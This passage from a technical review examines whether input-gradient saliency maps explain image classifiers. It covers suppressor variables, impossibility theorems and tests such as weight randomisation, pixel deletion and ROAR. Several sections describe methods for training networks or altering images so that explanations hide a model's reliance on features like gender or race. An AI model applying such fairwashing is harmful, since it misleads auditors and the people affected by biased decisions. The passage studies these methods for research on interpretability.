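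The samples give better support for a link with human perception. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the classes with the lowest participation ratios were deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140). Their samples were recognisable animals, even though the search started from noise. Most other samples looked like noise.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the problem. Near-linearity describes how the output changes close to an image. The theorems about random networks show that networks start out this way, and free directions suggest why training may leave the slopes in place. Superposition is one way for hidden layers to produce steep slopes. If many slopes remain uncorrected far from the data, we would expect large perceptual manifolds. These explanations also fit the view that networks learn faint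 but useful patterns that people overlook. Those patterns could account for some of the slopes, and the rest could be left over from before training.

The explanations differ on how much of the worst direction comes from the data, and transfer between networks helps to decide this. If the worst directions came only from each network's random starting weights, a perturbation made for one network would work no better on another than random noise of the same length.

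Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and averaged their outputs. Adversarial examples made for one of the twelve still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, close to the 91.1% from attacking all twelve. Flaws that arose independently in each network could not produce this result, so the networks must share something that affects which small changes fool them most. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the networks all learn weights resembling those of a linear classifier trained on the same data. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that correlations in the data lead different networks to pack their features in the same way. In their artificial task, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations determined how the features were packed.

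The twelve networks also shared a design, which could have produced similar slopes on its own. A linear softmax classifier is a better test because, unlike a maxout network, it has no hidden layers. On adversarial images that fooled a maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time. Some agreement would occur anyway, because networks tend to favour a few classes when they fail. Even so, a rate this high between such different classifiers suggests that the training data strongly influenced the direction.

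## Same predictions, different gradients: proofs and constructed models

In the function f = a + 50b, the steep slope in b has no effect on accuracy because b is zero in all the data. Researchers have found several other ways to separate a model's predictions from its input gradient, some by proof and some by training networks to have misleading gradients. How much each result matters depends on what someone wants the gradient to show and whether ordinary training produces the same effect.

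### Inputs that help without being informative

Brain researchers ran into one such problem with linear classifiers. A classifier can tell from electrodes on the scalp whether a person is imagining a movement of the left or the right hand, and researchers often assumed that the electrodes with the largest weights picked up the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this is a mistake. Suppose two electrodes record

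x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the signal that determines the right answer and d is an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The ideal classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which removes the disturbance completely. Its input gradient is (1, −1), so a saliency map gives both electrodes the same score. Yet x₂ contains nothing but the disturbance, and nobody could use it alone to guess the answer better than chance. An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable.

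The uninformative input can have the larger derivative. If the second electrode records the disturbance at a tenth of its strength, the ideal classifier is x₁ − 10x₂. In another example from Haufe's team, two classes differ only in the average value of x₁, but the noise in x₁ and x₂ is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

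The classifier does use x₂, however. Suppose s is either 1 or −1, and d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The classifier x₁ − x₂ is then always right. Shuffling x₂ across the examples lowers its accuracy to about 59%, below the 63% that x₁ alone would allow. The output is also sensitive to x₂, and x₂ contributes to nearly every score. The classifier therefore relies on x₂ in all three senses of the word, and the gradient correctly reflects this, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ contains information about the label.

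Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether it is clear what "using" an input means. If the patient's heartbeat gets stronger, both electrodes change by the same amount and the output stays the same. The output does change if someone alters x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, which is the kind of change the input gradient describes. Both facts are true of the same classifier, so an auditor has to decide which matters. A large derivative with respect to an applicant's sex might mean that a model discriminates, or that it removes an irrelevant effect of sex from some other variable. The auditor cannot tell which from the weights without knowing how the inputs vary together.

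Suppressors are probably common. Haufe and Wilming's team describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. They suggest that lighting and weather can act as suppressors in photographs. A network that judges the colour of fruit might use the background to correct for the lighting, and a faithful saliency map would then highlight the background, though it is unrelated to the fruit. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and even the scrambling test also give suppressors a score above zero, so switching to them does not help.

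For linear models, Haufe and Meinecke's team propose a correction that replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the first example, the output is s, which covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so the corrected scores are in the ratio 1 to 0. Brain researchers still use this method, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. The corrected scores show which inputs share information with the output, but they no longer show that the classifier needs x₂. Finding out both requires the original weights as well as the corrected scores.

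### Small changes in value, large changes in slope

A suppressor has a large derivative because the model needs it. A derivative can also be large when it makes almost no difference to the output. Take any function f of one input and add a small, fast wave:

f(x) + 0.01 sin(10000x)

Adding the wave 0.01 sin(10000x) to a function never changes its output by more than 0.01, but it changes the derivative by 100 cos(10000x), which can be as large as 100. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use such a wave to show that two networks with nearly identical losses can have very different loss gradients. If the wave depends on the sum of all the input values, the loss's derivative with respect to each input value changes by up to 100, while the loss still changes by at most 0.01. Srinivas and Fleuret add that small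 accidents of training can easily outweigh the tiny loss gradient of a confident network.

The proof shows that similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients. But the wave repeats every 0.0006, and neighbouring brightness values in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so about six waves fit between them. Where the wave's derivative is 100, a first-order estimate predicts that changing the input by 0.01 will change the output by 1, but the wave can change it by at most 0.02. An attacker would gain almost nothing from the wave, and averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 would remove the wave's contribution almost entirely.

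Trained networks show some of this behaviour. Smilkov's team found that a pixel's derivative fluctuates when they add noise too faint to see. But Simon-Gabriel's team found that the size of the loss gradient closely tracked the success of attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.5% of their range. That would be surprising if the gradients came mostly from waves much shorter than the distance the attacks move the input.

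### Adding the same function to every logit

The wave leaves the predictions nearly unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe a change that leaves them exactly the same. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit:

zₖ(x) + g(x) for every class k

Each exponential in the softmax then gains the same factor, exp(g), which cancels:

exp(zₖ + g) / (exp(z₁ + g) + exp(z₂ + g) + …) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …) = pₖ

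But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zₖ to ∇zₖ + ∇g. If g rose steeply with the pixels in one corner, the saliency map of every class would highlight that corner. Unlike the slope of 50 in an unused direction, adding g doesn't change the probabilities for any input, including noise and adversarial examples. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless. Their conclusion applies directly to saliency maps like those of Simonyan's team, who chose to differentiate the logit.

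A simple remedy is to differentiate a quantity in which g cancels. The loss is one such quantity, because the coefficients on the logit gradients sum to zero. The difference between two logits is usually a better choice, because its gradient does not shrink when the network is confident. This difference equals log(pₜ/pₖ), so two networks that give the same probabilities for every input have the same gradients for all their logit differences. Adversarial attacks do not have this problem, because the predicted class depends only on which logit is largest.

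Ordinary training is also unlikely to add a large g. In the last layer, each logit is the dot product of a weight vector wₖ and the activations h, plus a constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to wₖ is (pₖ − yₖ)h, and these derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average weight vector. With 100 classes and independent random starting weights, that average is only about a tenth as long as a typical starting vector, and weight decay shrinks it further. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately are not guaranteed to keep the average small. If it does stay small, the average logit should be close to constant across inputs. The probabilities would then almost determine each logit, and the gradient of a single logit would describe the classifier reasonably well.

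### Logits as a model of typical images

If logit gradients could look like anything, it is odd that those of ordinary networks so often trace the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation. They treat the logits as a model of how likely each combination of image and class is:

p(x, k) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Computing the probability of class k for a given image from this formula gives the softmax, so any classifier can be read this way. If all classes are equally common, the logit zₖ(x) equals the logarithm of the density p(x | k) plus a constant. The logit gradient then points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class k under this implicit density. Adding g(x) changes which images count as typical but not how the network classifies them. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that saliency maps look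 meaningful when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network. To improve the implicit density, they used score matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. It adds a penalty to the training loss, the average over real images of

(∂²zₖ/∂x₁² + ∂²zₖ/∂x₂² + …) + ½‖∇zₖ‖²

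The first part is low when the log density curves downwards at a real image, and the second is low when its slope there is small, so together they favour a density with peaks at real images. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a second network to increase the second derivatives instead, up to a limit, and a third with only a penalty on the length of the gradient. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, followed the logit gradient of a class, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the resulting image as that class.

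| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks with score matching and the gradient penalty also had the clearest saliency maps. Their maps were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without reducing the network's accuracy, while the reversed treatment gave the worst maps. The hypothesis predicts this, but score matching lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, so the networks did not make the same predictions, and their gradients may differ partly because they had learned different things. Perhaps smoothness alone improves the maps, since the plain gradient penalty, which doesn't aim at a realistic density, produced more recognisable images while lowering accuracy by only 1.4 points.

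The ordinary network also fits the hypothesis poorly. Its implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so a realistic density can hardly be the whole reason its maps look sensible.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps of all four networks to choose pixels to remove from the images they gave the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own maps did. This casts doubt on such tests, because a map can do well by containing information about photographs in general, even if it comes from a different network.

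### Networks trained to show a chosen map

Other teams set out to build networks whose maps mislead. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them a little further on the sum

classification loss + λ × (distance between the map and the desired map)

For example, a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex could leave the bias in place and train the network until its explanations no longer show it.

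In one version, the desired map highlighted only the frame of the picture, wherever the object was. Heo's team mostly used maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and from Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer with the gradients of a logit. When they trained against Grad-CAM, the new maps met the team's criterion for success on 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network. Across all the manipulations, accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Swapping the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" was harder. It worked about 95% of the time in the VGG19 network but hardly ever in DenseNet121.

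Heo's team tested whether one of their manipulated networks had changed its reasoning along with its map, which would make the new map accurate. They disturbed pixels in the order that each map ranked them. Disturbing the old map's highest-ranked pixels reduced the manipulated network's performance about as much as the original's, whereas disturbing the new map's highest-ranked pixels had less effect than disturbing random ones. So the manipulated network still depended on much the same parts of the image, and the new map was wrong about which parts those were.

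The results are less conclusive for input gradients, because Heo and colleagues drew most of their maps at a late layer rather than at the pixels. Training against another method's maps made the plain gradient maps at that layer misleading in anywhere from 0% to 92% of images. In a separate test, they trained VGG19 against its input gradient and examined the SmoothGrad maps, which average many nearby gradients. By the time these maps looked convincingly false, the network had lost about 10% of its top-five accuracy, which is how often the right class is among its five best guesses. Distorting such an average apparently requires a larger change to the function than distorting the gradient at one point.

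Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such networks can exist. Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with the score

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The discrimination is visible in the gradient. Suppose the bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input, and taxes are always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The new derivatives are 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. In a map of these numbers, the decision appears to depend almost entirely on income and taxes.

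Anders and colleagues extend this to curved data manifolds. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional input space. Two functions that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same slopes in the d directions along it, but their slopes in the other D − d directions can be anything. They prove that for any classifier and any desired map, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and has a gradient close to the desired map. If all derivatives and map values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the d fixed directions adds at most 1 to the total squared error and the others add nothing, so the mean squared error is at most d/D. With 120,000 input values and a 1,200-dimensional manifold, it is at most 0.01.

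The bound is weak for maps that are close to zero almost everywhere. Such a map's own mean square may be below 0.01, so an error of 0.01 could obscure it completely. The theorem also assumes that the data lie exactly on the manifold, but real photographs contain camera noise, which provides at least a little information about the other directions during training. Finally, the theorem doesn't show that training can produce the second classifier.

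Anders's team answered this last doubt by training new networks to copy the outputs of existing ones while showing the number 42 as the explanation of every image. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures, the new networks' explanation maps closely resembled the 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. For each dataset, a single new network produced misleading maps with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

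These gradients are all correct derivatives. If someone could raise an applicant's recorded taxes without changing the recorded income, the bank's new score would fall by 1,000 times the increase. The manipulated networks agree with the originals on real images but may respond quite differently to adversarial ones, and their gradients correctly reflect this. The gradient is no longer a guide to behaviour on real data because most of it describes how the output changes for inputs that never occur in real data.

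Anders and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold. In the loan example, applicants can differ in gender, or in income and taxes together. Projecting the gradient onto these directions gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, for both the undisguised score and the disguised one. For images, they estimated the manifold's directions from neighbouring training images or with an autoencoder. The projected maps had less speckle and were much harder to manipulate. But the estimate for CIFAR-10 took 48 hours on four GPUs, and an inaccurate estimate of the manifold produces a poor map. The projection also removes most of the sensitivity that adversarial attacks exploit, so it suits questions about ordinary images but not about security.

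### Does ordinary training do the same?

All these networks were trained to produce the false map, so they don't show that a network would acquire one by accident. Anders's team argue that ordinary training doesn't determine the slopes off the manifold, which are therefore "essentially chosen at random". On this view, an ordinary network's gradient should be very noisy but should not show a coherent false pattern, such as a 42 in every picture.

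Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which suggests that the gradients are not entirely random, since slopes that were random and independent in each network would not produce transfer. An ordinary network's gradient is therefore probably a mixture of slopes that affect its predictions on real images, systematic slopes that do not, and noise. The gradient map does not show which is which.

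Explanations can also change without any intention to deceive. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026), classifiers that measured distances between data points in different ways performed similarly, but their explanations differed. These explanations came from perturbing the data rather than from gradients, so the finding is only indirect evidence about saliency maps. But choosing a distance measure is a routine decision, and researchers may not expect it to affect the explanation.

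### Images altered to change the map

It is also possible to leave the network alone and change the picture. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise the difference between the maps of x and x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels originally most important. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. The search follows the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the team replaced the ReLU units with a smooth approximation during the search. They then tested the altered images on the original network. In their ImageNet examples, the picture looks the same and the predicted class does not change, but the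 map moves from the object to parts of the picture a person would consider irrelevant. The attacks also worked on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

Ghorbani's team required only that the predicted class stay the same, so the network's confidence could have changed along with the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, ruled this out by also penalising any change in the network's outputs. For each of six explanation methods, they gave each of 100 ImageNet images the map of another image, so a photograph of a dog could have the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. In one case, the map was a sentence saying that someone had manipulated the explanation.

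Curvature explains how this is possible. Consider all the inputs that give the same logit as the original photograph. They form a surface, and the input gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the logit unchanged, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. On a circle of radius r, for example, a walk of length t turns the perpendicular by t/r radians, so on a very small circle a short walk is enough to reverse it. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

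‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ λ × (distance from x to x′ along the surface)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1 and λ is the largest curvature in the region. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the curvature at an edge is infinite.

Changing the predicted class with a small perturbation requires a large gradient, while changing the saliency map requires a gradient that changes quickly with the input. A network can have one weakness without the other. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation can change its saliency map, but small perturbations can easily change its predicted class.

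The curvature bound also suggests a defence. Dombrowski's team calculated the map on a copy of the network in which a rounded function replaces each ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β rounds the edges more and lowers the bound on the curvature in proportion. With β around 1, the maps of the manipulated images looked like the original maps again. The team proved that, for a single unit, this rounding is the same as averaging the gradient over a certain kind of random noise. In deep networks, the results looked similar to SmoothGrad's. As with SmoothGrad, the improved map describes a smoother function than the network that classifies the images.

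These attacks search for the worst case, so they do not show how much the maps of ordinary photographs vary. The altered image's map is the true gradient at that image. But two pictures that look the same and receive the same outputs can have completely different maps, so a gradient at a single point cannot reliably describe which visible parts of the picture matter.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

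Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods cannot avoid counterexamples like those above. These methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values that compares the input with examples from the training data.

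The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one input moves within a distance δ of its present value, such as whether raising the input raises the output. It needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood, which is true of a black image or a typical training set. And the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with straight-line behaviour further away, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Suppose a user must decide between two behaviours from the scores alone. Then

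(worst-case success rate for the first behaviour) + (worst-case success rate for the second) ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores guarantee nothing better.

A case with one input shows why. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Between 1.5 and 2.5, one model equals x − 2, which rises, and another equals 2 − x, which falls. Both output 0 at 2. Below 1.5, each model follows a straight line to an output of −1 at the baseline. By completeness, the input's score is f(2) − f(0) = 1 in both models, so a user can't tell from the score whether raising the input will raise or lower the output. Changing the output at the baseline could produce any other score without changing either model near 2.

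The plain gradient, which is not complete, gives the right answers here, 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for a sufficiently small neighbourhood the gradient always shows whether a model responds to an input. As printed, their proposition allows one neighbourhood size to work for every differentiable model, which cannot be right, because a rapidly oscillating model can have zero slope at x and still change its output nearby. The claim holds for any single model, or for a group of models with a common limit on their curvature.

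A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how well the methods work on typical models. For the simple curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and under certain conditions on the baseline, Bilodeau's team prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to judge whether increasing a single input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They then checked the answers by moving the input up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the five datasets with a small number of named inputs. On MNIST, a clothing image dataset and CIFAR-10, every method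 was close to guessing.

Training did not reward these networks for deceiving anyone, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary training than the constructed networks are. The image results are harder to interpret. Each question concerned one randomly chosen pixel, and a single pixel usually has almost no effect on a classifier's output. With smaller changes to the pixel, the computed output sometimes did not change at all, so rounding may also have affected some of the correct answers. People who look at saliency maps usually want to know about regions. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiment did not test groups.

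*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result that goes further in one respect. Bilodeau's theorem requires models that can bend in many places, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* shows that scoring each input separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead and proves that this works for those functions, though the groups must be chosen first.

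Bilodeau's team recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then run it on many altered inputs. They prove that this works if the output can't change faster than some known rate L. To find out whether changing one input by up to δ ever moves the output by ε, one tests n random values in that range. If there is such an effect, the probability of detecting it is at least

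1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that does not exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model detect the effect with a probability of 92%. If L is 100, the same confidence requires more than 600 runs, and for large networks nobody knows a tight value of L. The cost also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs even with L = 1.

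## Tests with randomised weights, deleted pixels and planted features

Researchers can't check a saliency map directly, because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network uses, so they have tested maps indirectly. Some randomise the network's weights and look at whether the map changes, some delete the pixels that the map ranks highest, and some build images in which they have decided in advance which features matter.

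### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map explaining what a network has learned should at least change when random numbers replace the network's weights, because the weights hold whatever it has learned. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the first layer. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and tested small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the same format.

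The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did, even when every weight in the network was random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one example was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, and the rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero. Someone looking only at the absolute values could have mistaken a largely random network for the trained one.

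The team then shuffled the training labels, instead of randomising the weights, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

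Plain gradients pass because they depend on the weights. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient is the list of weights, so new weights give a new map. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, so only non-negative multipliers reach the first layer's filters. The map is the sum of the filters that the image activated, weighted by these multipliers. A filter is active only where it partly matches the image, so even random active filters resemble the image slightly. Adding up many of them partly reconstructs it. In the true gradient, the multipliers have both signs, and most of the resemblance cancels. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues that also found that guided backpropagation partly recovers its input.

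Gradient times input keeps the outline simply because a digit on a zero background still looks like a digit after multiplication by random numbers.

The team also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that uses no neural network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network classified the image as a bird may take the outline as the reason for the classification.

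Plain gradients can also produce edges when a network has learned nothing. One example is a network that slides a single random 3 by 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Where this pattern changes at an edge, the derivatives change too, and the edge shows up in the gradient map.

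### Objections to the randomisation test

The result for guided backpropagation may depend on the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a sensible map of a trained network and a map of an untrained one might both highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

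Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps rather than a numerical score, but the examples refute the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether.

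Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the test measures change. One of its measures, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures patch by patch. It includes a factor that depends on the covariance between the two patches and is close to zero if they are unrelated. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of ReLU networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

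Binder's team also doubt that a map should change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a correct map gives that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, the logits after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a correct explanation should stay similar too.

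The team ran its own comparison, replacing patches of a photograph with a blurred copy and checking how well each map predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, the opposite of the ranking from the randomisation test. Most members of the team had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they weren't neutral, but their point about noise doesn't depend on which method one prefers. A map that stays the same when the whole network changes has a serious problem, at least on that task, but passing the randomisation test isn't enough to show that a map is right.

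### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

A more demanding approach is to remove the parts of the picture that the map ranks highest and see what happens to the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their scores and replaced them one after another with random colours. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. If f(x) is the class score of the original image and f(xₖ) is the score after k replacements, the map's result is

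AOPC = average over images of [ (f(x) − f(x₀)) + (f(x) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x) − f(x_L)) ] / (L + 1)

where x₀ is the original image and L is the number of replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". To take invented numbers, suppose one ranking lowers the score from 10 to 4, 3 and 3 in three steps, and another lowers it to 9, 8 and 3. Both end at 3, but the first gets 5 and the second 2.5, because the first found the important squares earlier.

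The team compared layer-wise relevance propagation, the deconvnet and gradient maps on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Relevance propagation did best on all three, followed by the deconvnet. The team used one network, trained on the MIT Places training set, for both MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of photographs of places. The gradient maps did worse than replacing squares in random order on SUN397, but better on MIT Places, at least for the early replacements. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs lie further from the training data, where training has done little to determine the gradients.

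The team also point out that a gradient describes the effect of moving each pixel in one particular direction. Replacing a square with random colours moves its pixels a long way in arbitrary directions. A gradient map could therefore describe sensitivity correctly and still get a low score. The test comes closer to measuring contribution than sensitivity, and all five team members had worked on relevance propagation, which its inventors designed to measure contribution.

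The bigger problem is that the score may fall just because a scrambled picture is strange, since no training photograph contains squares of coloured static. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information the network needs, and most of the original drop came from their strangeness.

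### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker's team based their remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test on this observation. For every image in the training and test sets, they ranked the pixels by a saliency map of the original network and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. Then they trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each condition. If the map found the pixels that carry the information, the new networks should do badly. They made 540 altered datasets from ImageNet, Food-101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (species of birds).

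The table gives the accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels. A lower number means a better ranking. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that does not use the network.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% | 63.5% |
| Sobel filter | 44.3% | 69.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% | 66.8% |
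| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% | 10.4% |

Plain gradients did worse than random deletion on all three datasets. Standard SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap (65.0%) and Food-101 (83.1%).

However, these rankings use the signed value of each score, so a pixel with a large negative derivative comes last and stays in the picture, even though the output is very sensitive to it. Simonyan's saliency maps use the absolute value. When Hooker's team squared the scores, which gives the same ranking as absolute values, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random. An ordinary saliency map is therefore barely better than random rather than worse, which is still a poor result for a method with access to the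 whole network.

The two successful methods both use gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared adds noise to the image many times and averages the squared derivatives, while VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives. The two are closely related, because

average of g² = variance of g + (average of g)²

and for many images the average derivative is small compared with its fluctuations. The pictures suggest why these methods do well. They tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image.

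### What retraining does to the question

Retraining makes the test fairer, but the test then uses new networks instead of the one the map describes. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result therefore reflects which pixels matter in the dataset more than it reflects one particular model. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and that value determines the class. A network may use only the first, and a correct map would mark only the first. After that pixel is removed, a new network learns to use the second and still gets everything right, so the correct map fails the test.

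An artificial example from Hooker's paper illustrates the change of question, though the paper uses it to show the benefits of retraining. Each input has 16 coordinates,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. The vectors a and d are fixed, η is a disturbance that affects all the coordinates, and ε is independent noise. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four coordinates contain anything about the label. The team ranked the other twelve highest, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, deleting those twelve quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear model. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the four informative coordinates began to go.

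Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave a misleading result. But the twelve coordinates are suppressors, like the electrode that records only the heartbeat, and the original model needs them to cancel η. A new model can cancel η with the four informative coordinates alone. Deletion without retraining shows what the original model needs, but the result also reflects how that model reacts to unusual inputs. Retraining after deletion shows what some model could still learn from the remaining coordinates.

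A method can easily pass the randomisation test and fail the pixel-deletion test. A map passes the randomisation test if it changes when the network changes, and a map full of steep but useless slopes will do that. The deletion test requires it to mark pixels whose information isn't available elsewhere in the picture. The Sobel filter fails the randomisation test because its output doesn't depend on the network's weights, yet it beat the signed gradient in all three columns of the table.

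### A bias towards blurry maps

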